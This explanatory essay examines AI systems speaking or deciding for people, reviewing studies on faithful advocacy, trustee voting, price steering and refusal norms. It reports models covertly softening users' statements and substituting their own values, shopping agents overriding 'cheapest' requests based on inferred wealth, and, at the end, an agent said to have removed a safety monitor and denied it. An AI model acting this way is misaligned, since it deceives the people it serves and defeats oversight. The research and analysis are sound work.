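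The wording of the task also affects the results. Under Dietrich's original instructions, the fact-check always took precedence, and Claude was charitable only 10 percent of the time. This is weak evidence about loyalty to a role, because the model was following a higher-ranking rule. The 39 and 67 percent figures come from revised instructions that told the advocate to look for a valid core even in statements the fact-check contradicted.

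The results for the critical advocate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, give some support to the factual explanation. Gemini also evaluated each of the 30 statements five times. It stayed critical in all 22 evaluations in which it gave the statement the lowest factual score, but in none of the 56 in which it gave a score of 0 or higher. It seems to have had as much trouble attacking well-supported statements as Claude had defending distorted ones, although Gemini also assigned the factual scores itself.

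Politics may also explain the results. In English, Claude was charitable about half the time toward statements on economic policy and disputed research, but only 18 percent of the time toward those Dietrich called ideologically charged. All ten of these were positions associated with the American right, such as restricting asylum and requiring photo ID to vote. Because the group included no left-wing statements, the experiment can't show whether Claude was reacting to the politics or to weak factual claims.

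### Three causes of infidelity

When an AI softens the resident's statement, the resident needs to know why. The model may be unable to write a good case against immigration, perhaps because its training data contained few. It may be refusing to assert something false. Or its own values may favor the other side. Any of these could produce the same weak statement, but the effect of changing the request should differ depending on the cause.

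| Cause | What should happen in a test |
|---|---|
| Inability to imitate | The statement stays weak even when the user asks for the strongest possible case |
| Refusal to assert falsehoods | The model drops false claims on both sides and keeps true ones |
| Preference for its own values | The model weakens one side, even where the claims are true or no fact could settle the question |

Most of the experiments have at least two possible explanations. The models played the fictional characters well before the characters faded, so they had the ability at first but may have been unable to sustain it. Claude could write a charitable evaluation, since it did so 40 times out of 40 for plausible statements, but a false claim and an unwelcome one would have had similar effects. The paired requests about giraffes isolate the influence of the bet much better. Even there, a model might intend to be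 accurate but be unable to detect its own bias. Those requests also didn't ask the model to imitate anyone.

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) separate the causes better than the other studies do. They chose 220 questions with no correct answer, on subjects from public policy to etiquette and programming, and first forced each of six models to pick a side. In new conversations, they asked the same model to argue for a given side, discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, or advise a user who faced the decision personally.

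AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for the side the model had picked. Let s₁ be the score when the user's request or lean matches the model's side, and s₂ the score when it doesn't. Then

influence of the user = (s₁ − s₂)/2

influence of the model's own side = (s₁ + s₂)/2

A model that scores +4 and −4 follows the user completely, with an influence of 4 for the user and 0 for itself. A model that scores +3 and −1 follows the user only partly and leans toward its own side, with an influence of 2 for the user and 1 for itself. Dividing the user's influence by 4 gives an estimate of w.

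When asked to argue a side, the six models averaged 3.87 for the user's influence, a weight of about 0.97, and almost nothing for their own. They could therefore make a strong case for positions they had rejected, which rules out inability as a general explanation. A refusal to assert falsehoods is also an unlikely explanation on questions without a correct answer, although policy arguments usually include some factual claims.

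The same models behaved differently when discussing the questions with someone. On public policy, Grok 4.6 moved toward its own side, while GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models mostly followed the user's. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. When forced to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4 percent. All six models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on public policy.

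Across all subjects, the models criticized the user's position one-sidedly in 46 percent of these discussions when the user leaned against the model's side, and in 16 percent when the user leaned toward it. In 85 percent of the critical replies, the model never stated that it had a view of its own.

Pradhan and colleagues also tested whether the model's side was causing the slant in the three models whose internal activity they could change. They found a pattern of activity that indicated whether the model's side agreed with the user's, then shifted the models' activity against that pattern. Replies from Qwen3.8-27B had leaned toward its own side by 1.29 points, but after the shift they leaned the other way by 1.76. The shift also reversed the lean in another model's replies, but it barely affected Muse. When the task was to argue a given side, all three models still argued it at nearly full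 strength after the same shift. The models' own positions therefore seem to shape their advice but have little effect on arguments that a user explicitly requests.

That is good news for a resident who asks for the strongest case against the resolution. But Chalkidis found that GPT 5.4 mini wrote weaker texts against immigration than for it. The results may differ because the studies used different models and requests. Chalkidis's requests were more varied and realistic, while Pradhan and colleagues used a single wording that asked for the strongest good-faith argument. A model could also leave out a better argument, as Claude Fable 5 often left out a relevant paper, and a judge's score for how strongly the text takes a side wouldn't show it.

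The quality of the arguments is harder to assess. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four older models debate 145 moral and other contested questions. The models won more often when they defended the position they had favored beforehand. But another AI, comparing individual arguments, rated the ones models made against their own positions as clearer and more relevant. The judge in the debates tended to choose the same side of a question regardless of which model argued it. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, they would have won more often on their preferred side without arguing any better.

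The debaters also often switched to the judge's side when they could choose which position to defend and learned that the judge was likely to disagree with their original view. An AI at the hearing has no right to choose a side, but a model with the same tendency might make concessions to a council that favors the resolution.

A model that resists changing its own opinion may still be a good advocate for someone else's. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues and tried to change their answers, for example by presenting a counterargument first. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model's stance never changed. But the paper didn't ask the models to speak for another person.

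The resident's best response depends on the cause. A more capable model or fuller notes can help with inability. If the problem is a false figure, the AI should say so openly, and the resident can replace the figure. If the cause is the model's own values, the wording of the request may matter most. "Help me decide what to say about immigration" invites the model's advice and leanings, while "write the strongest case against this resolution" asks for advocacy.

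At a council hearing, questions for the resident may be hard to distinguish from questions for the AI that speaks for them. If a council member asks whether newcomers have been good for the city, the AI would have to treat this as a question to the resident, although a model usually answers such questions with its own assessment. The question might also come after an hour of others, when the resident's notes may have less influence on the AI's answers.

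## Whether an AI trustee's judgment serves the principal

When an AI answers a council member with its own assessment, it no longer expresses the resident's view. It could still help the resident if its judgment is better than theirs, as Burke thought his was better than his voters'. Fulay and colleagues compared AI delegates and trustees using a hundred invented American voters. Their results explain much about where a trustee's votes come from, but much less about whether those votes benefit anyone.

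### Turning interests into votes

GPT-4o wrote a biography for each of the 100 voters (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). The proposals covered ten contested topics, such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. Each proposal had an opposite version, which exposes any model that tends to say yes to everything.

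The four models that voted were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model, without mentioning any voter, whether each policy would benefit society as a whole, and treated the answer as the model's default.

As a trustee, the model scored the voter's well-being from 0 to 100 if the proposal passed and if it failed. A formula then turned the scores into a vote. One version uses a short-term score S and a long-term score L:

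U(α) = αS + (1 − α)L

The other uses scores u₀ to u₅ for six successive five-year periods:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

In both formulas, α lies between 0 and 1, and the trustee votes yes if passing the proposal gives the higher total. But α has nearly opposite meanings in the two. When α is close to 1, the first formula gives almost all the weight to the short term, while the second weights later periods almost as much as the first period. The paper's charts are easy to misread because they average results from both methods along a single α scale.

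One of the votes is simple enough to compute by hand. Maria is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents, and the proposal is universal healthcare. Claude gave passing it a short-term score of 55 and a long-term score of 70, and gave rejecting it 75 and 50. With the first formula, the totals are:

Yes: 55α + 70(1 − α) = 70 − 15α

No: 75α + 50(1 − α) = 50 + 25α

The two are equal at α = 0.5, so the trustee votes yes below that value and no above it. As a delegate, Claude predicted that Maria would vote no. To compare the formulas, we assume that her short-term scores apply to the first five years and her long-term scores to each of the five later periods.

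| α | First formula (yes, no) | Vote | Second formula (yes, no) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.5, 52.5 | Yes | 62.8, 80.6 | No |
| 0.9 | 56.5, 72.5 | No | 313.0, 259.3 | Yes |

The value of α expresses how much Maria cares about the next few years compared with later ones, so no fact about healthcare determines the right value, and whoever sets it decides her vote. Fulay and colleagues tried a range of values, which is reasonable in an experiment, but a company offering such a trustee would have to choose one or ask Maria.

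In another example, α makes no difference. Margaret is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o scored a government pension for everyone over 65 at 85 and 90 for her, and no pension at 50 and 40, so the trustee votes yes whatever weight it gives the long term. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote no because she believes in self-reliance. The trustee's reasoning covered her medical bills and her family's finances but not that belief. The votes differed because the trustee left her principles out of her interests, not because it looked further ahead.

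### Which voters the trustee moved

The table shows how often votes on contested policies agreed with the model's default. The trustee figures come from settings that weighted the long term heavily.

| Group of votes | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters | 78% | 81% |
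| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Republicans account for more than the entire net rise in overall agreement. They make up 36 percent of the voters, so their 43-point rise adds about 0.36 × 43 = 15.5 points. Independents add less than one point, and Democrats subtract about two. The delegates had already predicted that Democrats would nearly always vote as the model would, so agreement among Democrats could not rise much.

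The 19 percent figure may be too low, because nobody could check the delegates' predictions against real votes. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, describe earlier simulations that exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. If these delegates also exaggerated the differences between parties, part of the apparent drift is the trustee correcting that exaggeration.

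The drift on immigration is hard to explain away. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent, and support rose with every model, from 59 to 77 percent with Claude Sonnet and from 64 to 100 percent with GPT-4o mini. For three of the models, the results with the opposite wording rule out a habit of saying yes as the explanation. When the proposal was to limit or reduce immigration, the share of no votes rose from 68 to 96 percent with Claude Sonnet, from 65 to 90 percent with Claude Haiku and from 70 to 93 percent with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o mini it fell slightly, from 75 to 71 percent.

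Models agreed with their own default less often as trustees than as delegates in 5 of the 40 combinations of model and topic, counting only the main wording of each contested proposal. The largest drop was for Claude Haiku, which by default opposed letting employers and colleges consider race and gender. It voted that way 57 percent of the time as a delegate and 26 percent as a trustee.

### Why agreement with experts proves little

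On the five topics where experts largely agree, the trustee's votes usually moved toward the experts' position. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. Agreement with the experts rose from 68 to 87 percent for Republican voters and from 79 to 88 percent for low-income voters. The gain was 17 points with Claude Sonnet and 4 points with Claude Haiku.

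Only GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts less often as a trustee than as a delegate. Its votes contradicted one another. It voted to allow genetically modified food for every voter, but also voted to ban it 97 percent of the time. It voted to keep tariffs low every time, but also voted to raise them 97 percent of the time. Claude Haiku's votes also conflicted on modified food, but not on tariffs. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini was not capable enough to produce reliable scores. Its rise from 62 to 73 percent on contested policies is therefore weak evidence of political drift, especially as its trustee votes moved away from its default on most of the reversed proposals.

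Even the larger models' gains are ambiguous, because their defaults already matched the experts' positions almost entirely. Fulay and colleagues describe the match as complete, but their list shows Claude Sonnet rejecting the statement that modified food should be allowed because it is safe. A trustee that ignored the voter and repeated its default would have scored almost perfectly. To tell whether a model is using good judgment or repeating its default, researchers would need topics on which the default is wrong and the evidence the model is given is right.

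The default question was about society, while the trustee was supposed to consider one person. The answers may have been similar because these policies really are good for almost everyone, or because the model judged the policy first and then found reasons why Maria or Margaret would benefit. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because its only measure of a voter's welfare was the model's own score.

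These four models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. The two larger models changed their votes more between the roles than the smaller ones did, so it isn't clear that more capable models would change theirs less. Fulay and colleagues suggest that researchers ask real people whether they endorse a trustee's reasoning once they understand the tradeoff.

### Trustees and advisers for real people

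A bargaining game is a fairer test of a trustee, because a player's interests are just a sum of money. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Each color was worth a different amount to each player, and players earned a bonus for the value they gained. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help, and could choose on each turn whether to use it. An "Advisor" suggested moves, a "Coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "Delegate" made the move without letting the player veto it. Despite its name, the Delegate was a trustee, because it chose the moves itself.

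Earlier groups without AI captured 53.7 percent of the largest possible gain. Access to the autonomous agent raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the Advisor and 2.6 for the Coach. Zhu and colleagues think players spoiled good suggestions by changing them into cautious, even swaps. But the increase from the autonomous agent was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The AI also took about ten seconds of each sixty-second turn, which left players less time to consider its advice and may have made the Advisor look worse than it was.

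When asked which they would choose for another game, 19 percent of players chose the autonomous agent and 44 percent chose the Advisor. They may have undervalued a good trustee, or they may have cared about playing the game themselves. The experimenters assigned the value of every chip, so the AI could not substitute its own idea of what a player should want, and b in the earlier condition for useful discretion was close to zero. Nothing guarantees that b would be that small in an immigration hearing.

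Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute measured people's well-being directly, though they studied an AI that advised people rather than one that spoke for them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), they assigned 2,302 people to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies as a control. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. More than 60 percent did so even when the stakes were high.

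Their well-being was no better than that of the control group, who had talked about hobbies, and immediately after the conversation it was slightly worse. Giving the model personal information raised well-being a little compared with advice given without it, but not above the control group's level. This was a tough test, because the chatbot gave the control group advice too, and the trial was only 20 minutes with an old model. Still, people's willingness to follow an AI is poor evidence that it serves them.

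Yudkowsky's version of the trustee appeals to what people would want if they knew more. Deliberative polls come close to measuring this. A random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used four such polls as a standard for judging AI influence. They recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss one of 12 policy topics with one of six models, while the rest talked to a model about travel. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction after the policy discussions as it had in the polls. The travel conversations had no such effect.

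This is the most encouraging result for the trustee, because it compares a model's influence with something other than the model's own opinion. But it compares average shifts, so a model could match the poll's overall result and still mislead many individuals. Hewitt and colleagues also left out immigration, because relevant information had changed since the last poll. And the poll has authority because its participants made up their own minds after a discussion. A trustee that predicts where the discussion would have led, and votes accordingly, skips that process.

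Developers could instead train a trustee on how people's lives turn out. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimized for well-being, proposes optional follow-up surveys of users. In response to the charge of paternalism, it argues that users should be able to see why a model pushes back and to override it, but concedes that this would not remove all paternalism.

### Spending money the user seems to have

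Agents that shop for people already make trustee-like judgments. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 experiments in which 13 agents recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programs. The users were 32 synthetic people, all named Alex, who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood. Each agent could look up this information or, in some conditions, infer it from the user's email. Every user had access to the same 200 options at the same prices.

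The main measure was how much more the five options an agent recommended cost, on average, for wealthy users than for poorer users who made identical requests. Eight of the 13 agents recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every type of decision that produced enough valid results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall, with a gap of $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. With GPT-5.5, the gap was $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance.

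If a wealthy user just says "find me a flight," recommending a more expensive one may be good service. A wealthy traveler might well pay more for a direct flight, and a human assistant would probably assume so. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the more expensive options made these users worse off. But when users made neutral requests for flights and insurance, the agent's recommendations for wealthy users were about 36 percentile points higher in the price range than those from an agent that knew nothing about the user, while its recommendations for poorer users were only about 2 points lower, which could be chance.

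That defense fails when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, although the same list included a flight for $91. An obedient agent's five recommendations would also average more than $91, but they would be the same for both users. The $208 gap was by far the largest of the three that Priyanshu and colleagues report in detail. It was $21 with GPT-5 and $20 with Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that capable agents mostly follow an explicit instruction but are still influenced somewhat by what they have inferred about the user. The agents rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides price.

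Setting a price limit, such as $200, worked better than asking for the "cheapest" option. It brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable agents, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent can interpret "cheapest" as cheap for someone with this user's income, but a price limit leaves it little to interpret. The ceiling on how many newcomers an AI may name in the resident's statement is the same kind of restriction.

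Hiding information narrowed the gap only if users hid the right kind. Hiding financial details brought the gap for flights below $20 for all 13 agents. Hiding employment details increased GPT-5.5's gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the agent relied more on the remaining clues. Agents still inferred wealth when they could read only emails. Claude Opus 4.8's gap for flights was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could read all ten, probably because agents opened the financial emails first and the later ones reduced their influence.

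The agents may have been trying to serve each user's interests, or they may just have associated wealthy people with expensive things. Either way, a trustee that learns more about its principal can make more guesses about what the principal "really" wants, and so has more chances to override what the principal said.

### When many people share one trustee

A trustee could improve each person's judgment and still make a group's decisions worse. Suppose 101 residents vote on a factual question, such as whether a new bus route will cover its costs. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all let the same AI decide how they vote, and it is right 80 percent of the time, each resident votes more accurately than before. But they are now all right or wrong together, so the majority is right only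 80 percent of the time.

Real voters read the same news and copy their friends, so their mistakes are correlated and the human majority would do worse than 98 percent. The argument requires only that a shared trustee makes their mistakes more correlated. Fulay and colleagues warn of this as algorithmic monoculture, which means many decision-makers relying on the same system.

Using several companies' models helps only if the models make different mistakes. If the errors of every pair of trustees have a correlation of ρ, averaging n trustees reduces random error as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

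n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.8, the result is about 1.25. A thousand trustees would then be barely better than one.

No one has measured ρ for AI trustees in politics, but the available evidence is not reassuring. Priyanshu and colleagues found that agents from different companies tended to recommend expensive options to the same synthetic users, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 among the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. Some of that similarity may be sensible, and correlated recommendations don't necessarily mean correlated errors. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences in how their six models changed people's opinions, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have missed moderate differences.

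On questions of value, a shared trustee can make voters look more alike than they are. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, delegates for Democrats agreed with the model's default 92 percent of the time and delegates for Republicans 19 percent, a gap of 73 points. For trustees, the figures were 86 and 62 percent, a gap of 24 points. A council that received the trustees' votes would conclude that the parties broadly agreed on questions where, as far as the delegates could predict, the voters strongly disagreed.

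A defender of the trustee can reply that well-informed people *should* agree more, and that losing mistaken opinions about vaccines does no harm. Real deliberation does bring people closer. In the polls that Hewitt and colleagues used, it shrank the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. But conversations with the AI models did not shrink the gap, so the invented voters' convergence can't be taken to show what better information would do.

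AI delegates share mistakes too. Qi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict how more than 10,000 Americans voted in three presidential elections. The predictions were right for about 85 percent of individuals, but the predicted vote shares within some demographic groups were off by ten points or more. Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer did not help, because the model repeated the same mistakes. Telling it to be fair could double the error for a group.

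Removing gender from the voter descriptions given to the model cut Claude's largest error for a gender group by 42 percent, while removing race raised the average error for racial groups by more than 40 percent. Nobody could have worked out in advance which details to remove, but Qi and colleagues could find out because the voters had reported their real votes. An auditor of trustees has no record of how people would have voted with better judgment, so shared mistakes can go unnoticed for longer.

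### Limiting the trustee to facts

The best answer to these objections is to narrow the trustee's job. The principal decides what matters and how much, and the AI judges only which option achieves it. People with different values would then get different answers from the same model, and the AI could still help those who lack the time to study a question.

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested something close to this with survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. The voters had stated their positions on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy on a scale from 1 to 11, and had rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only these answers and named the party each person should vote for. Atkinson and Saproza then scored how well a party suited a voter:

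score = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + w₃|x₃ − z₃|)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, w is how important the issue is to the voter, and z is the party's position according to political scientists. A party two points away on an issue of importance 5 loses ten points, and a perfect match scores zero.

Gemini chose a better match than the party they had voted for in the case of just over half of the voters. It chose the same party for just over a third and a worse match for about 12 percent. The average gain was 7.84 points, roughly the same as moving 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. People with the least interest in politics, whom a trustee is supposed to help, gained 43 percent more than those with the most. However, nobody followed the advice, and voters may have had good reasons for their choice beyond the three issues.

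Gemini picked the best-scoring party for just under 70 percent of voters, and its errors leaned right. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of the sample, compared with about 20 percent for the formula that used the experts' ratings. Most of the additional recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the center-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to 2 percent, compared with the formula's 5 percent. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, the defaults leaned liberal instead, so a company can't assume it knows which way a trustee will err.

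Atkinson and Saproza couldn't determine the cause. Gemini may have believed that the CDU/CSU was softer on immigration than the experts thought, which would be a factual error. It may also have given immigration more importance than the voter did, which would replace the voter's values with others. A recommendation combines factual judgments with value judgments, so if a trustee claims to stick to facts, no one can check.

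A stricter design would separate them. The model could list each party's position on each issue, with sources, and ordinary software could apply the voter's own weights. For Maria, the model would estimate how universal healthcare would affect her taxes, her premiums and her parents' care, and Maria would set α. Margaret could add her belief in self-reliance to the list and weight it as she liked. Many people would find it hard to put numbers on such things, and the choice of which facts to list can also favor one side.

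## When an AI should refuse to speak for someone

Maria can set her own weights only if the AI agrees to help, and sometimes a model refuses. Suppose the resident's notes for the hearing make three points: the city is changing too fast for people who value a settled community, its foreign-born population has doubled in five years, and a named immigrant family on the resident's street sells stolen goods. The population figure is wrong, and the resident has no evidence against the family. The AI could respond in four ways.

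| Response | What the council hears | What the resident knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Full delivery | All three points, argued as well as the AI can | What the statement says |
| Open refusal of the whole task | Nothing from the AI | That the AI has declined |
| Partial delivery with notice | The point about community, perhaps with the correct figure | What the AI left out or changed, and why |
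| Covert weakening | A milder case, perhaps with a concession to the other side | Nothing, because the draft looks like the AI's best work |

Covert weakening doesn't have to be deliberate. If a model's values affect the text without the model detecting it, the result is the same weakened statement, and the resident is just as unaware of the change.

### What the resident loses

How much each response costs the resident depends on how much time is left. Score the best statement the resident could get as 1 and silence as 0. Let k be the value of a weakened statement and a the value of the best substitute, such as a draft from another AI or the resident's own words. Let q be the chance that a resident who knows about the problem finds that substitute in time. If a is larger than k, the expected values are:

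- covert weakening: k
- open refusal: qa
- the same weak draft with notice: k + q(a − k)

The table uses invented values, with k = 0.3 and a = 0.8.

| When the resident could learn of the problem | Covert weakening | Open refusal | Weak draft with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The night before (q = 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| At the lectern (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The best argument for an AI covertly weakening a resident's statement is that a weak statement at the lectern is better than none. This justifies offering the weak draft, but not hiding that it is weak. Telling the resident can't lower their score, because they can always use the weak draft if they find nothing better.

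A weakened statement can also be worse than silence. If it concedes that immigration has enriched the city, a council member can quote the resident in favor of the resolution, and k falls below zero. The resident has then used their three minutes and lost the chance to find someone else to speak for them. They also have no reason to complain or change providers, so the company never learns that it failed them. After an open refusal, the resident still has the time slot and knows they need another way to fill it.

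If the AI explains before the hearing that it dropped the accusation against the family because it is unsupported and could be defamatory, the resident has a reason to leave it out too. Secrecy looks more attractive here because a resident who learns of the omission may take the accusation elsewhere. But a resident who isn't told may notice the omission during the hearing and make the accusation aloud.

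### How lawyers and doctors decline

American lawyers can argue for views they reject, but Rule 1.16 of the Model Rules also lets them leave a case for any reason if this does the client no material harm. A lawyer may leave even if this harms the client when the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant. However, a court can order the lawyer to stay, and a lawyer who leaves must give reasonable notice, allow time to hire someone else and hand over the client's papers.

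An AI under this rule could refuse to deliver the resident's statement the night before the hearing, but it couldn't abandon the resident halfway through because it disliked where the argument was going. If it refused, it would return the notes and any research it had done. Since an AI can read the notes in seconds, it would seldom have an excuse for declining late.

Rule 6.2 lets court-appointed lawyers ask to be excused if the client or cause is so repugnant to them that it would probably impair their work. The exception is meant to protect the quality of the representation, and that purpose applies well to AI. A model that can't write a strong case against immigration, for whatever reason, should tell the resident so.

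English barristers have much less choice. Under the cab-rank rule, a barrister must accept a suitable case from a solicitor, whatever they think of the client or the cause. They can decline for reasons such as a conflict of interest, a full diary or the lack of a proper fee. The rule doesn't apply when members of the public approach a barrister directly, but a separate rule forbids turning them away because their case or opinions are objectionable. Thomas Erskine gave the classic defense of the principle in 1792, when he represented Thomas Paine, whom the government was prosecuting for *Rights of Man*. If advocates could choose whom to defend against the Crown, Erskine said, "the liberties of England are at an end". He lost his post as attorney general to the Prince of Wales for taking the case.

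Under the cab-rank rule, an AI would have to write the resident's statement even if its developer found the view distasteful. The rule would also protect the developer, because nobody could infer from the statement that the company agreed with it.

Barristers can evade the cab-rank rule by claiming to be busy, and the rule still provokes dissent. In 2023, more than 120 lawyers, including barristers, declared they would not prosecute peaceful climate protesters or help new fossil fuel projects. Evasion would be easier to detect in an AI than in a barrister, because an auditor can send an AI the same request for opposite sides of an issue a thousand times.

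Doctors who object to a procedure on grounds of conscience may decline to perform it, but they must help the patient get care elsewhere. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, requires them to tell the patient that he or she can see another doctor and to make sure the patient has enough information to do so. If the patient can't readily arrange this, the doctor must. Ontario's regulator goes further and requires an "effective referral" to someone who is available and doesn't object, a policy that the province's Court of Appeal upheld in 2019.

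Not all doctors accept such duties. In *Religion, Conscience, and Controversial Clinical Practices* (2007), a survey of 1,144 American doctors by Farr Curlin and colleagues, 86 percent thought an objecting doctor must tell the patient about all the options, and 71 percent thought the doctor must refer the patient. A patient whose doctor silently leaves out an option is in much the same position as a resident whose AI covertly weakens their statement.

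Under the doctors' rule, an AI that objects would tell the resident that it won't write the statement, then help them find another way to be heard. It could name other services or explain how to send the council a written comment. Doctors sometimes reply that a referral makes them complicit in what they oppose. That is a serious objection from someone with a conscience to protect, but a model may not have one, which makes its objection weak. The duty to refer fits refusals based on distaste. It makes no sense for the accusation against the family, which the AI refuses to write because nobody should spread it.

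### Five thresholds for refusal

One advantage of having the AI refuse only what is illegal is that the developer doesn't draw the line. Legislatures debate laws in public, courts interpret them, and the same law applies to the resident and to a neighbor on the other side. But some governments make it a crime to criticize them, and an AI that followed all such laws would enforce their censorship. The law also permits a lot of cruelty, and often nobody knows whether a statement is illegal until a court decides. For example, the accusation against the family is defamatory only if it is false and, in many places, only if the resident was careless about the truth.

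Serious harm to others is a more direct test. If the charge against the family turns out to be false, a retraction won't reach everyone who heard it. But almost any political argument can harm someone if it succeeds. The resident's opponents could say that a statement against immigration harms would-be immigrants, and the resident could say that the resolution harms low-paid workers. An AI that counted such harms would have to decide the issue before the council did. The test works better if it covers only harm that the statement itself does to identifiable people, such as exposing them to threats, and leaves out the effects of a policy the council is free to reject.

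Refusing to deceive the audience protects the hearing itself. If the resident asks for fifty letters signed with invented names, the council will misjudge how many people agree. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments US regulators received on internet rules in 2017 were fake. But an AI might mistake ordinary advocacy for deception. Every advocate emphasizes some facts and omits others, and the council expects this from a speaker who has signed up to oppose a resolution. A false claim about who is speaking, or how many people are speaking, is different because the council has no reason to discount it.

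A false figure also misleads the council, and the AI can object to it without judging the resident's values. But people are entitled to be wrong in their own name, other speakers can correct them, and the AI may be mistaken. The AI may also be quicker to find faults in claims it dislikes, and Dietrich's experiment did not rule this out.

Lawyers handle this risk with a duty that depends on how sure they are that evidence is false. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer must not offer evidence they *know* is false, but may choose whether to offer evidence they only reasonably believe is false. Much the same rules apply when lawyers address legislatures and municipal councils. An AI could likewise remove the claim about the foreign-born population, which public records contradict, but only warn the resident about a prediction it doubts. In both cases the AI can still present the rest of the statement,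 so a false claim rarely justifies refusing the whole task.

The remaining ground for refusal is mere disagreement with the message. The US Supreme Court gave this ground some support in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), when it held that Colorado could not force a website designer to create wedding sites expressing a message she rejected. A company could argue that its model's texts are also the company's own expression, and that a reluctant advocate does poor work.

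But a designer's refusal affects few people, and a couple turned away by one designer can hire another, while a developer's refusal can affect everyone who uses its model, including people whose app doesn't name the model it runs on. Pradhan and colleagues also found that models argued well for positions they had rejected when users asked them to, so reluctance need not produce poor work. If disagreement did make the statement worse, it could justify a refusal, but the AI should then give that as the reason.

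### What OpenAI and Microsoft tell their models

According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company intended the February 2025 version to list every reason for which its models should refuse a request. A user can cite such a list when a model declines for a reason that isn't on it. That version also contained the line "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", which Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* singled out as a major shift.

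In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to obey instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as is safe. If the model can't carry out an instruction, it should say so and then try to follow the remaining ones, refusing altogether only if there is no way to proceed. An AI speaking for the resident would therefore deliver what it can, say that it left something out, and refuse openly if it can't deliver anything.

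The rule has a gap when a deployer has given conflicting instructions. Under the same passage, the model should typically ignore an instruction that a higher-ranking one overrides, but the passage leaves unclear whether the model must mention this to the user. It also makes an exception for privileged information. Suppose the deployer of an app for public comments secretly instructs the model to keep all statements on immigration moderate. That instruction would override a resident's request for a forceful statement, and the model might not be free to explain why it won't write one. It could still say that it can't write a more forceful version, which is all the resident needs to know to go elsewhere.

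The current Spec, from October 2026, addresses the question under honesty and transparency, one of its values. Newsroom America reports that this means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". A model that softens a statement but presents it as the strongest case it can make would not be truthful about what it has done. Users can still ask for one side, so a model has no reason to decline the resident's request just because it is one-sided.

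Mowshowitz notes that when the new version explains the purpose of its highest-ranking rules, it puts more emphasis on exposing private information and breaking the law, and less on physical harm. Those rules could matter for the family if the resident's notes include the family's address. The new text also suggests asking for clarification or offering a safer alternative where that would help, which gives the model other options before refusing.

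OpenAI's models don't always follow these rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a week before the rulebook update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. If an AI refused to pass on a resident's statement and then falsely denied refusing, its refusal would be covert rather than open.

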